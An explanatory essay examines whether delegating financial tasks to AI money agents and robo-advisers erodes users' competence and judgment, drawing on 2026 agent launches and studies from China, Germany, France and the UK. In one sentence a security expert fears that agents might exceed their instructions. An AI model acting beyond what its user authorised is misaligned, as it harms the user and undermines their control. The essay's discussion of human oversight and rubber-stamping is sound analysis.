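# Does delegating to AI agents erode people's own financial competence and judgment?

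## What people hand over to AI money agents, and what they might lose

An AI money agent is an AI system that can carry out financial actions for a person, such as paying, switching or investing, as well as give advice. Large technology companies offered such agents to ordinary consumers during 2026. Robo-advisers are an older type of automated service that builds an investment portfolio from a questionnaire and then manages it or recommends changes. Both take over work that many people find tedious or do badly. But people also learn to handle money, and to notice when something is wrong, by doing that work. A person who hands it over for years may become unable to manage alone or to tell when the agent has made a poor choice.

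Ruth and Owen, an invented household, have three financial jobs to do this month. Their broadband bill has gone up from £38 to £46. They have £9,000 in a savings account that pays 1.2% when another bank pays 4.2%, so they miss out on £270 a year in interest. And Owen's pension, which he meant to keep 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, has drifted to 70% in shares after a good year on the stock market. Rebalancing it means selling some shares and buying bonds.

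An advice-only system points out the three problems and explains what to do, but leaves the couple to do it. Ruth rings the broadband company and fills in the application for the new account. Owen looks for his pension password, can't find it and puts the job off. A confirm-before-act system proposes each action and carries it out only after the user approves, so the couple handle the month's finances by tapping to approve three notifications. Under full delegation, the system acts without asking each time. Ruth and Owen state their aims once and then get a monthly summary, which they may not open.

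A competent agent would leave the couple's money in much the same place under confirm-before-act and full delegation. Advice only would probably leave it in a worse place, because of Owen's password. Suppose the 4.2% account locks money in for a year and the couple need a new roof in the spring. Under advice only, Ruth learns of the lock-in while filling in the form. Under confirm-before-act, it is mentioned somewhere in the notification. Under full delegation, they may not learn of it until the roofer asks for a deposit.

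### What the agents can do in late 2026

The finance feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026 only gives advice. Subscribers in the US can link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money each month.

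Meta went further in September with Muse, a personal agent that runs its own web browser, fills in forms, negotiates and buys things. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises lowering a bill as one of the agent's uses. Muse requests the user's approval before a purchase and keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. It launched in the US, free for most purposes.

OpenAI's rival agents are called dots, and since 13 November they have been able to pay by card. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. In practice, Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the buyer reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet opened only to American subscribers on the Pro plan, but on 2 December OpenAI extended the agents themselves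 to the Plus plan worldwide. One of the everyday tasks in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is the same as Ruth and Owen's, catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal.

Both companies plan to let agents act without the user approving every step. Meta executives argued that people who must approve every small action start to approve by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the card network Visa are working on payments that need no manual checkout each time, within spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules that the user sets. Steele writes that OpenAI eventually wants the agents to have more control.

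Banks are the main obstacle to letting outside agents move money. Within one week in October, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents may not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised connections can still read balances. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. In *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, a reporter told CBS News that some customers had given an agent their username and password, against their bank's terms. JPMorgan and Schwab are also bringing out their own automated tools. If Ruth were American, she could therefore have an outside agent work on her broadband bill today, but she would probably need a tool that her bank accepts to switch her savings. Owen's rebalancing is routine work for a robo-adviser.

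### What people ask AI to do with their money

The best data on actual use dates from just before these products existed. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), most of them at the consultancy Stripe Partners, analysed 1.53 million prompts that 6,304 people in the US and India typed into ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The participants were paid volunteers and younger than the general population. The researchers split the chat histories into single-topic conversations and trained a classifier to label what the user wanted. They sorted the labels by how much authority the user gave the AI: to inform a decision, to shape it, or to act. Half of the US participants and 44% of those in India had at least one conversation about financial services in the three months.

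| Authority given to the AI | Example of a request | Share of US finance conversations | Share of Indian finance conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | "How does compound interest work?" | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | "Should I refinance?" | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | "Transfer £500 to John via PayPal" | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several labels. Requests that left part of the decision to the AI, such as finding the best savings account and moving the money there, rounded to zero in both countries. The American 0.3% is roughly 45 of about 15,000 conversations. Nearly all the requests to act were instructions for budgeting and tracking.

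The chatbots of autumn 2025 could do little with anyone's bank account, so few people had reason to ask. This result is therefore not evidence that people refuse to delegate. The classifier is also less reliable for delegated decisions, because real examples were so scarce that 96% of its training examples for them were synthetic. It may have missed some, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to change the overall result.

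People can hand over much of their thinking about money without giving an AI access to their accounts, so the middle row matters more for the question of competence. In over half of the American conversations, people sought analysis or a recommendation. Some of these requests were for troubleshooting, such as when a card was charged twice. But Americans asked for the best product or strategy (14.4%) more often than they asked to learn how something works (10.8%). In India, the shares were 17.7% and 16.0%.

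Figures on willingness to delegate tend to come from interested parties. PYMNTS, a trade publisher for the payments industry, reported from its own research arm that 37% of AI "power users" now use AI as their main tool for managing money. Power users are enthusiasts by definition, and they may only consult the tool rather than delegate to it. In the same research, consumers wanted an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase. This fits the conversation data reasonably well, since people there use AI to think through decisions but want to make the final choice themselves. Others hold back because they fear security failures. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he was tempted to use the current agents but would not trust them with his banking details, because criminals might exploit the agents or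 the agents might exceed their instructions.

### What there is to lose

Financial competence is the knowledge, skill and attention a person needs to manage money without help. Knowledge includes understanding what a fixed-rate account is and why a pension holds bonds. Skill is being able to open an account, dispute a charge or move a pension. Attention means knowing roughly what comes in, what goes out and what has changed lately.

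Supervising an agent also draws on two other abilities, which it makes sense to include in a broader definition of competence. Financial judgment is the ability to tell whether a financial proposal suits one's own aims and circumstances, and when to doubt it. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Owen is badly calibrated if he feels sure he understands his pension but can't make sense of it without the agent's explanations.

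A person can lose one of these and keep the others. After two years of full delegation, Ruth might still be able to explain compound interest, open a savings account in ten minutes, and recognise that a friend's £46 broadband bill is too high. But she might have no idea what her own household pays for broadband, because she hasn't looked at a bill since the agent took over. A financial literacy quiz would not detect this loss of attention.

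Retained understanding is a broad term for what a user can still explain, decide and do unaided after a period of delegation. Losing some practical skills, such as filling in a bank's application form, seems to matter little if the agent does the job better. Losing judgment and attention seems more serious. The agent lacks information the user hasn't given it, such as the state of the roof, and a bank can suddenly block its access. The company that makes it also has its own interests. Muse carries no advertising, for example, but Meta told Axios that it was exploring commerce as a source of revenue. And when an agent must get the user's confirmation before acting, the user's judgment is one of the safeguards, so if it weakens, the design protects less than it appears to.

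### Routes to loss and routes to gain

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, while forgone learning is the failure to acquire one because the system did the work from the start. Ruth, who managed the bills for fifteen years, risks skill decay. Her daughter, who gets her first salary and her first agent in the same month, risks forgone learning, which may be harder to notice because she has no earlier level of skill to compare against.

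Financial competence and judgment both depend on practice. Attention can fade much sooner, because a person who no longer pays the bills no longer sees them. Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using an outside aid to avoid remembering or reasoning. A shopping list is a harmless example. Offloading becomes a problem when the person later needs something they never learned.

Delegation can also affect how people supervise a system in two more ways. Automation complacency is checking too little on a system that usually works, as when Owen stops reading proposals after forty sound ones. Automation bias is following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when Owen reads a proposal, wonders whether the new account has a lock-in, and relies on the agent's summary even though the bank's terms are one click away. Either habit can lead to rubber-stamping, which means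 approving proposals without examining them, so that approval no longer separates good ones from bad. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because most of a good agent's proposals should be approved. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that a reviewer rejects. Researchers can measure it with a planted error, a deliberately wrong but harmless proposal that tests whether the reviewer notices.

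Delegation could also leave people more competent. A user who watches an agent move idle cash each time a rate drops may pick up the habit. A notification can draw attention to a bill the user would otherwise have left unopened. An hour saved on comparing broadband tariffs can go to a larger question, such as whether the household is saving enough. These benefits aren't automatic. Users can learn by imitation only if they can see what the agent did and why, and they may well spend the spare hour on something other than their finances.

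How much competence people may lose by delegating also depends on what they were doing before. In *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?*, the pseudonymous British blogger The Investor (2026) cites an estimate that £327 billion sits in accounts paying less than 1.5% interest, though he suspects that most of it is in small sums. The owners of that money are not practising switching accounts, so if an agent switched for them, they would lose little competence and earn some interest. The Investor adds that if agents spread, people who don't use them will get worse rates, as customers who stayed with High Street branches did when online accounts paid more. People who want to keep in practice may therefore have to accept less interest.

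### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

Muse reached the public in September 2026 and ChatGPT Wallet in November. Skills fade over months and years, and the effects of missed learning may take a decade to appear. Almost no study has followed users of AI money agents for anywhere near that long, so the evidence has to come from people who handed comparable work to a robo-adviser, a chatbot, a spouse or an autopilot.

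Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, had already used this method, comparing ad blockers, recommender systems, robo-advisers and spam filters to work out who is likely to control AI agents. They did not study competence, but one of their findings may be relevant to it. Inboxes became much cleaner while outsiders' organised capacity to contest how spam filtering worked collapsed. Similarly, a household's savings could grow while its members come to understand their finances less, though Gamba and colleagues give no evidence that this happens.

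Borrowed cases mislead when they differ from household finance in ways that matter. Four questions help to sort them.

1. *Was the skill there before?* A veteran pilot and a first-year student can both lean on automation, but only the pilot has flying skills to forget. A finding about skill decay in experts says little about people who never learned, and most people are not experts in pensions.
2. *Did the user keep practising?* Some arrangements leave a regular share of the work with the person, as advice only does with Ruth's forms. If ability holds up in such a case, the remaining practice may be the reason, and the result would not carry over to full delegation.
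3. *How soon did errors show?* A driver on the wrong road usually finds out within minutes and can learn to trust the device less. Owen could hold the wrong mix of shares and bonds until he retires. Cases with fast feedback are a fair guide to broadband bills and probably too cheerful a guide to pensions.
4. *Did anyone test unaided ability?* People often do better with a tool than without it, and a study that measures them only with the tool in hand can establish its usefulness. To find out what they have retained, someone has to take the tool away and set them the task again, ideally beside a comparison group that never had it.

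## Robo-advisers that invest for their clients, in China and Germany

Commercial robo-advisers appeared in the US around 2008 to 2012, so they have a longer record than AI money agents. In the standard service, as Gamba and colleagues describe it, the client only fills in a questionnaire about her finances, her goals, how long she can invest and how much risk she will tolerate. An algorithm uses her answers to assign her a risk category, and each category has a model portfolio of exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a single share). From then on the software invests new contributions and rebalances the portfolio without her, so Owen's lost password wouldn't have mattered if such a service had run his pension.

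Clients use their own judgment mainly when answering the questionnaire, which is unreliable. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* (2026) reports a trial with about 10,000 investors at a Chinese robo-adviser, which uses eleven questions to give each client a risk score and assign them to one of five categories. Changing the order of the possible answers changed people's scores and their investments. A client who can't tell that her category is wrong will hold the wrong portfolio, and automatic rebalancing will keep restoring it.

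Robo-advisers differ in how much they leave to the client. In *Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto and Rossi classify them by how much they personalise advice and by whether the client approves each trade, can override the algorithm, and can talk to a human.

Many clients of robo-advisers still manage some of their investments themselves. Changes in those accounts reflect the clients' own decisions, while returns on the robo-adviser's portfolio don't measure their competence. Economists call the robo-adviser's effect on the self-managed accounts a spillover. Measuring it comes fairly close to testing clients' unaided ability, although they can still look up what the robo-adviser holds before choosing their own investments.

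### BangNiTou's clients and who they were

BangNiTou, which means "help you invest", is a joint venture between Vanguard, an American fund company, and Ant Group, which operates the Chinese payment app Alipay. It opened inside Alipay in April 2020, with a minimum investment of about $140 and a yearly fee of at most 0.5%. New clients receive a recommended strategy and can switch to another within limits. After that, clients delegate all trading to BangNiTou. They can see every fund it holds for them, and the app offers quarterly portfolio reports and short articles about investing.

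Hao, Hu and colleagues, in *Beyond Performance*, randomly sampled 100,000 of the roughly one million investors who registered between July and December 2020. Their data run from July 2019 to March 2021 and cover both the BangNiTou accounts and the funds the same people picked for themselves on Alipay. The median client was 29, had the equivalent of about $3,500 in the app, and gave BangNiTou about $145, or 2.4% of their Alipay investments.

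Clients therefore kept practising. They watched a robo-adviser manage a small amount of money while they managed the rest, which is very different from handing over a household's finances. Hao and colleagues also included only people with at least three transactions before joining and at least three after, which, along with some gaps in the data, cut the sample to 74,090. That rule excludes anyone who largely stopped choosing funds after joining, and these people are the most at risk of losing the skill.

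People who choose a robo-adviser already differ from people who don't, and those differences can be mistaken for effects of using one. Aristei and Gallo (2025), in *Financial literacy, robo-advising, and the demand for human financial advice*, used a 2023 Bank of Italy survey of about 5,000 adults. Each extra correct answer on a seven-question financial quiz was associated with a 3.4-percentage-point lower chance of having consulted a robo-advice platform in the past year. Among people with the same quiz score, those who were more confident in their financial abilities were more likely to have used one. In China, by contrast, BangNiTou's clients were already better diversified than other Alipay investors before they joined. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore make robo-advice look harmful in Italy and helpful in China, even if it had no effect on users in either country.

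Hao and colleagues dealt with this by matching. They took 300,000 Alipay fund investors who had not joined but resembled the clients in age, sex, type of city and wealth. For each client, they picked the non-client whose investing over the previous year was most similar, then compared how much the two changed afterwards.

### What changed in the accounts they ran themselves

Clients improved relative to their matches on every habit that Hao and colleagues reported in this way, but by very different amounts.

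| Habit in the self-run account | Improvement relative to non-clients, as a share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Concentrating money in a few funds | 20% |
| Trading funds one at a time, without regard to the whole portfolio | 15% |
| Buying last month's top performers and best sellers | 6% |
| Buying the past year's winners | 2.6% |
| Favouring funds with lottery-like returns | 1.9% |

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 20% of a standard deviation moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An improvement of 2% of a standard deviation moves them up less than one percentile.

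The measure of concentration adds up the squares of each fund's share of the portfolio. One fund gives a score of 1, two equal funds give 0.5 and three give 0.33. The average client started at 0.51. After clients joined BangNiTou, their score fell by about 0.05 more than non-clients' did, which is roughly a third of the difference between holding two equal funds and holding three. Clients' funds also moved less closely together than before, so clients weren't only buying near-duplicates.

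The second habit is harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues counted how many trades an investor made per day of trading, reasoning that someone who makes several trades at once is thinking about the whole portfolio. That may be true, but an investor who buys five popular funds in one afternoon also scores well.

Most of the improvement in fund choice comes from clients' choices worsening slightly less than those of non-clients. Clients put 49% of their new fund purchases into the past year's top performers before joining BangNiTou and 66% afterwards. Non-clients shifted in the same direction, and Hao and colleagues attribute a difference of less than one percentage point to BangNiTou. They suggest that fund sellers, who promote recent winners, counteracted whatever clients had learned.

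### The randomly shown advertisements

Matching cannot account for other changes that happen when someone joins. For example, someone might take an investing course, rearrange her own funds and sign up to BangNiTou in the same month. Hao and colleagues could address this because Alipay showed a pop-up advertisement for BangNiTou to randomly chosen users from October to December 2020. About 8.1% of the people who saw it joined, compared with 3.5% of those who did not see it.

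Because chance decided who saw the advertisement, both groups should have had the same proportion of people taking courses. If the group that saw it later invested better, its extra sign-ups would be the likely reason, as long as the advertisement did not affect investing in any other way. Economists call this kind of chance variation an instrument.

The improvements held up on five of six measures, but not on buying the previous month's eye-catching funds. The estimates were generally three to four times as large as those without the instrument, which is a reason to doubt them. For example, concentration fell by an estimated 0.41 from an average of 0.51, which would be like going from two equal funds to ten. The robo-adviser that would have prompted this change typically held $145.

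The advertisement itself may have taught people something, or just reminded them to look at their funds. In the sample behind these estimates, it raised sign-ups by only about six percentage points. The estimated effect of BangNiTou is therefore about sixteen times the difference between people who saw the advertisement and people who didn't, so even a slight effect of the advertisement itself would look like a large effect of BangNiTou.

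The groups were also no longer purely random. The economist Jonathan Reuter pointed out in *Discussion of Beyond Performance* (2022) that requiring trades before and after had skewed the sample. The rule removed nearly two-thirds of the people who neither saw the advertisement nor joined, but only a quarter to a third of everyone else. The advertisement results still support a real effect, but I would not put much weight on the estimated size.

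### Did the clients learn anything?

Hao and colleagues conclude that BangNiTou educates its clients. They infer that people learn by imitation, because copying a portfolio is easier than applying a principle. Clients who read the portfolio reports, which list the actual funds, moved their own choices closer to BangNiTou's on all five measures. Clients who read the educational articles were no different from non-readers on four of the five. If clients were coming to understand investing, those who read the articles should have changed too.

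The copying was slight, though. In the first quarter after joining, clients who read BangNiTou's reports put 1.11% of their own fund purchases into funds that it also held for them, compared with 0.92% for clients who did not. Reuter called these effects economically small, and people who open reports may be keener investors anyway. Clients also did not adopt the most distinctive features of BangNiTou's approach. It kept 64% of the money it managed for them in index funds, which track a market instead of trying to beat it, while the index share of the accounts they managed themselves fell from 29% to 26%. It held 62% in share funds, while the portion in their own accounts rose from 71% to 80%. These are raw averages, and a growing appetite for shares among all investors may explain part of them. But they suggest that clients had not absorbed the strategy.

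They also had little time to absorb it. The average client opened BangNiTou 17 times a month for a total of 161 seconds, or less than ten seconds a visit. Clients who spent more time there changed more, but mainly in making several trades on the same day. Their concentration score fell by 0.004 more than that of the others, which fell by 0.083. Clients who started with the worst habits improved most on nearly every measure, as expected if they had the most to learn. However, extreme scores tend to move back towards the average anyway, and this part of the analysis did not compare clients with non-clients.

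It seems most likely that some clients saw a portfolio spread over many funds and began to spread their own money more widely. That is a useful habit and a small gain in skill. Nobody tested the clients' knowledge, so we don't know whether they understood why it works. Reuter proposed surveys inside the app to find out. He also noticed that clients' own risk-adjusted returns seemed to start improving before they joined, which BangNiTou could not have caused.

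The study followed clients for eight months at most, which is too short to establish whether the habit lasts. One of its four authors, Yu Zhang, worked for Ant Group, and other Ant employees helped to process the data. Ant had a commercial interest in a finding that its product educates people, and outsiders cannot easily check proprietary data, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

### A German bank's customers

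In *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied a robo-adviser that a large German retail bank launched in 2014. It leaves more decisions to clients than BangNiTou does. Clients state how much they want to invest, for how long and at what risk, and the tool recommends a mix of assets. They must then choose index-tracking funds, actively managed funds or a combination, and can change the suggested products before investing.

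By October 2017, 11,145 people had joined, of whom 4,488 were existing customers with an investment history at the bank. Loos and colleagues compared these customers' portfolios before and after joining. They repeated the analysis on only the part of each portfolio that the robo-adviser did not cover.

| Measure | Average before joining | Change in the whole portfolio | Change outside the robo-adviser |
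|---|---|---|---|
| Share in risky assets | 44.6% | +9.5 points | +2.1 points |
| Concentration (0 to 100) | 20.3 | −11.7 | −1.4 |
| Share of equity in German companies or funds | 35.4% | −10.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Share in index funds | 11.6% | +20.6 points | +1.3 points |

The middle column shows how customers' overall portfolios improved, but the evidence on whether they became better investors is in the last column, which covers the accounts they ran themselves. If Owen moved half his savings into a well-diversified fund that a robo-adviser had chosen, his overall portfolio would improve at once, even if he had learned nothing. In the German accounts, diversification improved about an eighth as much outside the robo-adviser as it did overall, and the use of index funds rose about a sixteenth as much. The robo-adviser reduced customers' tilt towards German investments, but that tilt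 grew slightly in the accounts they ran themselves. They also traded more in those accounts, which may just have cost them money.

The robo-adviser may not have caused even the small gains. The bank timed its marketing campaigns at random, and whole portfolios changed at least as much among customers who joined after a campaign as among those who joined on their own. That makes it less likely that people joined because they had already decided to invest differently. But Loos and colleagues did not repeat this check for the accounts outside the robo-adviser. They planned a comparison with matched customers who never joined, but the 2024 paper does not include it.

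The Sim Kee Boon Institute's *Rethinking Financial Advice* (2026), a newsletter from Ma's university, presents the findings as evidence that robo-advisers improve portfolios and help investors learn. The evidence for better portfolios is strong, but the evidence for learning consists of changes of one or two points, one of them in the wrong direction.

### Trials, games and surveys

An earlier Indian study by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), *The promises and pitfalls of robo-advising*, first raised the possibility that robo-advice educates investors. According to Hao and colleagues, the tool proposed a better mix of stocks and investors approved each trade, much as a French savings robo-adviser leaves the decision to the saver. Poorly diversified investors spread their money more widely after adopting the tool. Adopters also chased trends less and became less prone to the disposition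 effect, the habit of selling winning stocks while holding on to losing ones. But they could still consult the tool, so their better trading does not show that they could have managed without it.

*When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 195 people played a trading game with six assets. Half of them could ask a chatbot for advice. Those with the chatbot sold 23% of their losing holdings when they had the chance, compared with 14% for the others, and earned slightly more. The chatbot always advised holding whichever asset had the highest price. Players could have worked out this rule and applied it alone, but the game had no later round without the chatbot to test whether they had.

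Surveys and reviews tend to report no gain in clients' financial literacy or habits, but the evidence is thin. *Smarter Investors* (2025) surveyed 150 investors in the United Arab Emirates and found no statistically significant link between using a robo-adviser and investing with discipline. A survey that small could easily miss a real effect, and respondents rated their own literacy instead of taking a test. In *Evaluating robo-advisors through behavioral finance*, Eichler and Schwab (2024) reviewed 80 publications and concluded that robo-advisers compensate for clients' lack of knowledge but do little to teach them. This is a reasonable description of how the services work, but it isn't a measurement of what clients know.

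A British trial did take the tool away. For the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, Chak, Croxson and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*, randomly varied people's access to an automated adviser on repaying loans. Professional Adviser puts the number of participants at nearly 3,500. They had to divide a sum of money among several debts, in nine games that each came in easy, medium and hard versions, according to the Money and Pensions Service's *Does robo-advice improve people's loan repayment decisions?*

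People made better repayments with the tool, but having used it barely helped them when they later had to decide alone, even if it had come with explicit tips. Reuter, who also worked on this trial, told Boston College that former users split their money equally between cards with different interest rates, or cleared the smallest balance first because it felt good. The people who improved most had worked through every problem without help. Chak and colleagues conclude that the tool crowded out learning by doing, in this case over a very short period.

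The trial used hypothetical debts, and participants had much less exposure to the tool than a client would get over months. Still, it is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned help and then tested people without it. British participants who used the tool solved fewer problems themselves, while BangNiTou's clients still chose funds for nearly all their money. This difference in practice may be why the Chinese study found a small gain and the British one found none. An AI money agent that managed all of Ruth and Owen's finances would leave them with even less practice than the British participants had.

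## A French robo-adviser that proposes and leaves the decision to the saver

In August 2017 the French asset manager Amundi added a robo-adviser to the workplace savings plans it runs. Unlike BangNiTou, which trades for its clients without asking, Amundi's robo-adviser changes nothing until the saver agrees. It is an early and narrow form of confirm-before-act, with several years of records from savers investing real money. Bianchi and Brière (2026) used those records in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* to study whether savers who keep the final say stay attentive to their money, and how much keeping it costs them.

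### How the service works

Each year, employees in these plans receive part of their pay as a sum to invest across funds their employer offers. The money is locked in for five years or until retirement, but they can move it between funds at any time for free. Before 2017, they had no advice on how to choose among the funds.

An employee whose firm has signed up can switch on the robo-adviser for one or more of her accounts. After the usual questionnaire, which here also covers her knowledge of finance, the software proposes a mix of funds from the same menu she already had. The screen shows this mix beside her current one, by type of asset and fund by fund. If she accepts, the software makes the trades, and she can change them straight away. If she refuses, the service ends, according to Brière and Bianchi's *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (2022), an earlier version of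 the study. Users paid an average fee of 0.05% of the account, compared with 0.01% for savers in general.

From then on, the software checks whether her account has drifted too far from the mix she accepted. If it has, she gets an email suggesting that she log in. The website proposes trades to restore the mix, and the software carries them out if she agrees. If the gap remains a month later, she gets a second email, and after that the emails stop. The average user received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year.

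### Drift and rebalancing in a €10,000 account

Suppose a saver accepts a mix of 30% shares and 70% bonds, and share prices then fall by 30% while bond prices stay the same. Amundi keeps its alert thresholds confidential, so assume that she gets an alert when the proportion in shares is more than 5 percentage points off target.

| | Shares | Bonds | Total | Proportion in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
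| At the start | €3,000 | €7,000 | €10,000 | 30% |
| After the fall | €2,100 | €7,000 | €9,100 | 23.1% |
| After rebalancing | €2,730 | €6,370 | €9,100 | 30% |

The gap of 6.9 points triggers an email. To close it, she has to sell €630 of bonds and buy shares that have just lost nearly a third of their value. If share prices then return to their old level, she will have €10,270, compared with €10,000 if she had ignored the email. If they fall by another 20% instead, she will have €8,554, compared with €8,680. Rebalancing keeps her risk at the level she chose, but it can leave her with less money than ignoring the email would.

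### The comparison with people who declined

By November 2018, 14,635 people at 770 firms were using the robo-adviser in 18,164 accounts. Bianchi and Brière had monthly records of those accounts from January 2016 to June 2021. They compared the users with a random sample of 20,000 people who had begun to sign up and then declined. More than nine in ten of those who began did not finish. Before the launch, both groups held 16% of their savings in shares and logged in about equally often, but users had smaller accounts and were more often men.

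Bianchi and Brière measured how much each user's behaviour changed after joining and subtracted the change over the same months among people who declined the offer. This removes the effect of events that hit everyone, such as a market crash, and of lasting differences between people. As with BangNiTou, it can't remove the effect of anything else that changed when a person joined. The results were similar when they instead compared users with people who ignored the offer, or with people whose employers never made it.

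To measure the effect of the alerts, Bianchi and Brière also had to identify the months in which decliners would have received one. They did this by applying the rule that triggers the emails to the decliners' accounts. Because decliners had never accepted a target mix, they used the mix each one held when completing the questionnaire, reasoning that she had preferred it to the proposal. If her account later moved away from that mix by more than the threshold, they counted that as an alert she would have received.

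This comparison is more convincing than the one around sign-up, because markets largely determine when an alert comes. Its weakness is that it measures decliners against a target mix they may no longer want. For example, someone who deliberately moves into bonds as she nears retirement counts as drifting from her target.

### What savers did after an alert

After joining, users logged in 0.28 more times a month than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of about one login a month. Excluding the month of joining halves that increase, to fewer than two extra logins a year. In the 2022 version, the effect was largest just after sign-up and faded after about three months, at least temporarily. The login records end in November 2018, so they cover at most the first 15 months of the service.

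Alerts got people to rebalance. In the month of an alert, users were 29 percentage points more likely to do so than decliners whose accounts had drifted in the same way, and they logged in about 0.3 more times. Their distance from the target share of equities fell by 4.6 points relative to decliners, which is large compared with the average distance of 6.2 points at the time of an alert.

The alerts mainly stopped market swings from turning into lasting drift. Bianchi and Brière measured the change from the month before an alert to the month after. Users ended up only 0.6 points closer to their target than in ordinary months, while decliners ended up 4 points further away, so the result doesn't mean that users closed three-quarters of the gap.

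Savers rebalanced after 44% of alerts. When they did, they followed the robo-adviser's suggestion exactly 85% of the time. They may have been approving the proposals without checking them, but the proposals only restored a mix the savers had already approved, so there was little to catch. Nobody planted errors to see whether savers would notice.

There is better evidence that savers used their judgment at sign-up, when most people said no. In a follow-up on the same service, *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (2026), Bianchi and Brière found that women were about 2 percentage points less likely than men to accept proposals that did not raise their holdings of shares, and about 4.5 points less likely to accept those that did. So at least some savers were responding to what the proposal contained. But joining is a bigger decision than how to respond to an email about drift, and people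 may read the first proposal more carefully than later ones.

### What the final say cost

Users' returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to those of savers who declined the service, when the average return was 3%. Users also increased the proportion of their savings in shares by 3 points, from an average of 22%. The extra shares explain only a little of the gain, because even if shares had beaten everything else in the plans by 10 points a year, holding 3 points more of them would have added 0.3 points to returns.

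To isolate the effect of rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared users with 1,295 decliners whose own mix was already within 5 points of the proposed one. Users still did better by 1.2 points a year, so nearly half of the gain seemed to come from how they adjusted their portfolios over time. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. In the 2022 version of the paper, which used less data and a different comparison group, Bianchi and Brière had estimated the total gain at 5.4 points. They urge caution because the period is short, and their estimate of the gain in expected returns drops to between 0.5 and 1 point if they assume that the rewards for taking risk stay constant over time.

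They then calculated that the same users would have earned only slightly more if the software had rebalanced automatically at every alert. The paper gives the average difference as 0.025% a year in one place and 0.054% in another, which is €2.50 or €5.40 on a €10,000 account. The difference varied widely between users. Keeping control cost the 5% who lost most at least 2.9% a year, while others came out well ahead because they had ignored an alert at a lucky moment.

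These results are hard to reconcile. If rebalancing earned users an extra 1.2 points a year, ignoring more than half of the alerts should have cost them much more than a twentieth of a point. The calculation may miss losses that build up slowly, because it uses returns in the month after each decision. Users may also have done better than people who declined to join for reasons unrelated to the alerts. The low cost of control is probably the safer result, since it comes from comparing the same people's accounts under two rules and doesn't depend on who chose to join.

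Asking investors first had a much larger downside in an experiment by Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*. They gave 742 people in the UK £50 each to invest over ten weeks, and paid the final value to 100 of them chosen at random. One group had no help, and another received advice that they had to carry out themselves. For a third group, the software carried out its recommendation each week unless they overrode it.

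| Group | Weeks in which the portfolio moved in the right direction | Average loss from poor choices |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 19% | £10.00 |
| Advice only | 40% | £5.37 |
| Automatic, with override | 90% | £2.55 |

The loss is the difference in value between a participant's portfolios and the best ones for someone with her attitude to risk. Lambrecht and colleagues expressed this difference as a guaranteed sum she would value equally. The loss was £2.82 greater when people were left to act on the advice themselves than when it was carried out for them, a difference of over 5% of their money in ten weeks.

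The main reason is probably how fast prices moved. Two of the assets in the experiment either nearly tripled in a week or lost 90%, so a portfolio could be badly out of line by the end of it. The French savers held mostly cautious funds that drifted slowly, and they only had to click to accept a proposal. Asking first has little downside when a late answer does little harm. That is true of Owen's pension but less true of the couple's savings account, where they would lose £22.50 in interest for every month they left a proposal to switch unanswered.

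The experiment also gives some evidence that people may pay attention even when they don't have to approve the software's decisions. In the last week, 56% of the automatic group visited the website, compared with 42% of those who got advice and 36% of those with no help. About two-thirds of the automatic group's visits were only to check or confirm what the software had done. But everyone received weekly reminders, and by then many people in the other two groups had moved all their money into a cash-like asset, so they had less to look at.

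### When markets fell

The French savers rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts when share prices were falling, in October to December 2018 and February to March 2020, compared with 48% the rest of the time. Those who did rebalance during these downturns followed the proposal about as often as at other times.

This is the situation in the worked example, where the saver has to buy shares that have just lost 30%. Something similar happened in the experiment, where participants in the automatic group strayed further from the recommended mix after a week in which every risky asset lost money.

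Some savers may have had good reasons to ignore the emails. A person who feared for her job in March 2020 might sensibly have wanted to hold fewer shares than when she answered the questionnaire. The records don't show whether a saver had such a reason or was too frightened to log in. Neither design identifies which savers have changed their minds. Automatic rebalancing would have bought shares for both kinds of saver, while requiring confirmation left both with whatever mix the market had produced.

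### Whether savers became more capable

Users did not measurably change how often they rebalanced without a proposal. An increase would have suggested that the alerts had taught them to rebalance, and a decrease that they had come to rely on the alerts. But savers had rarely rebalanced on their own to begin with, about once every four years per account, so there was little room for a decrease.

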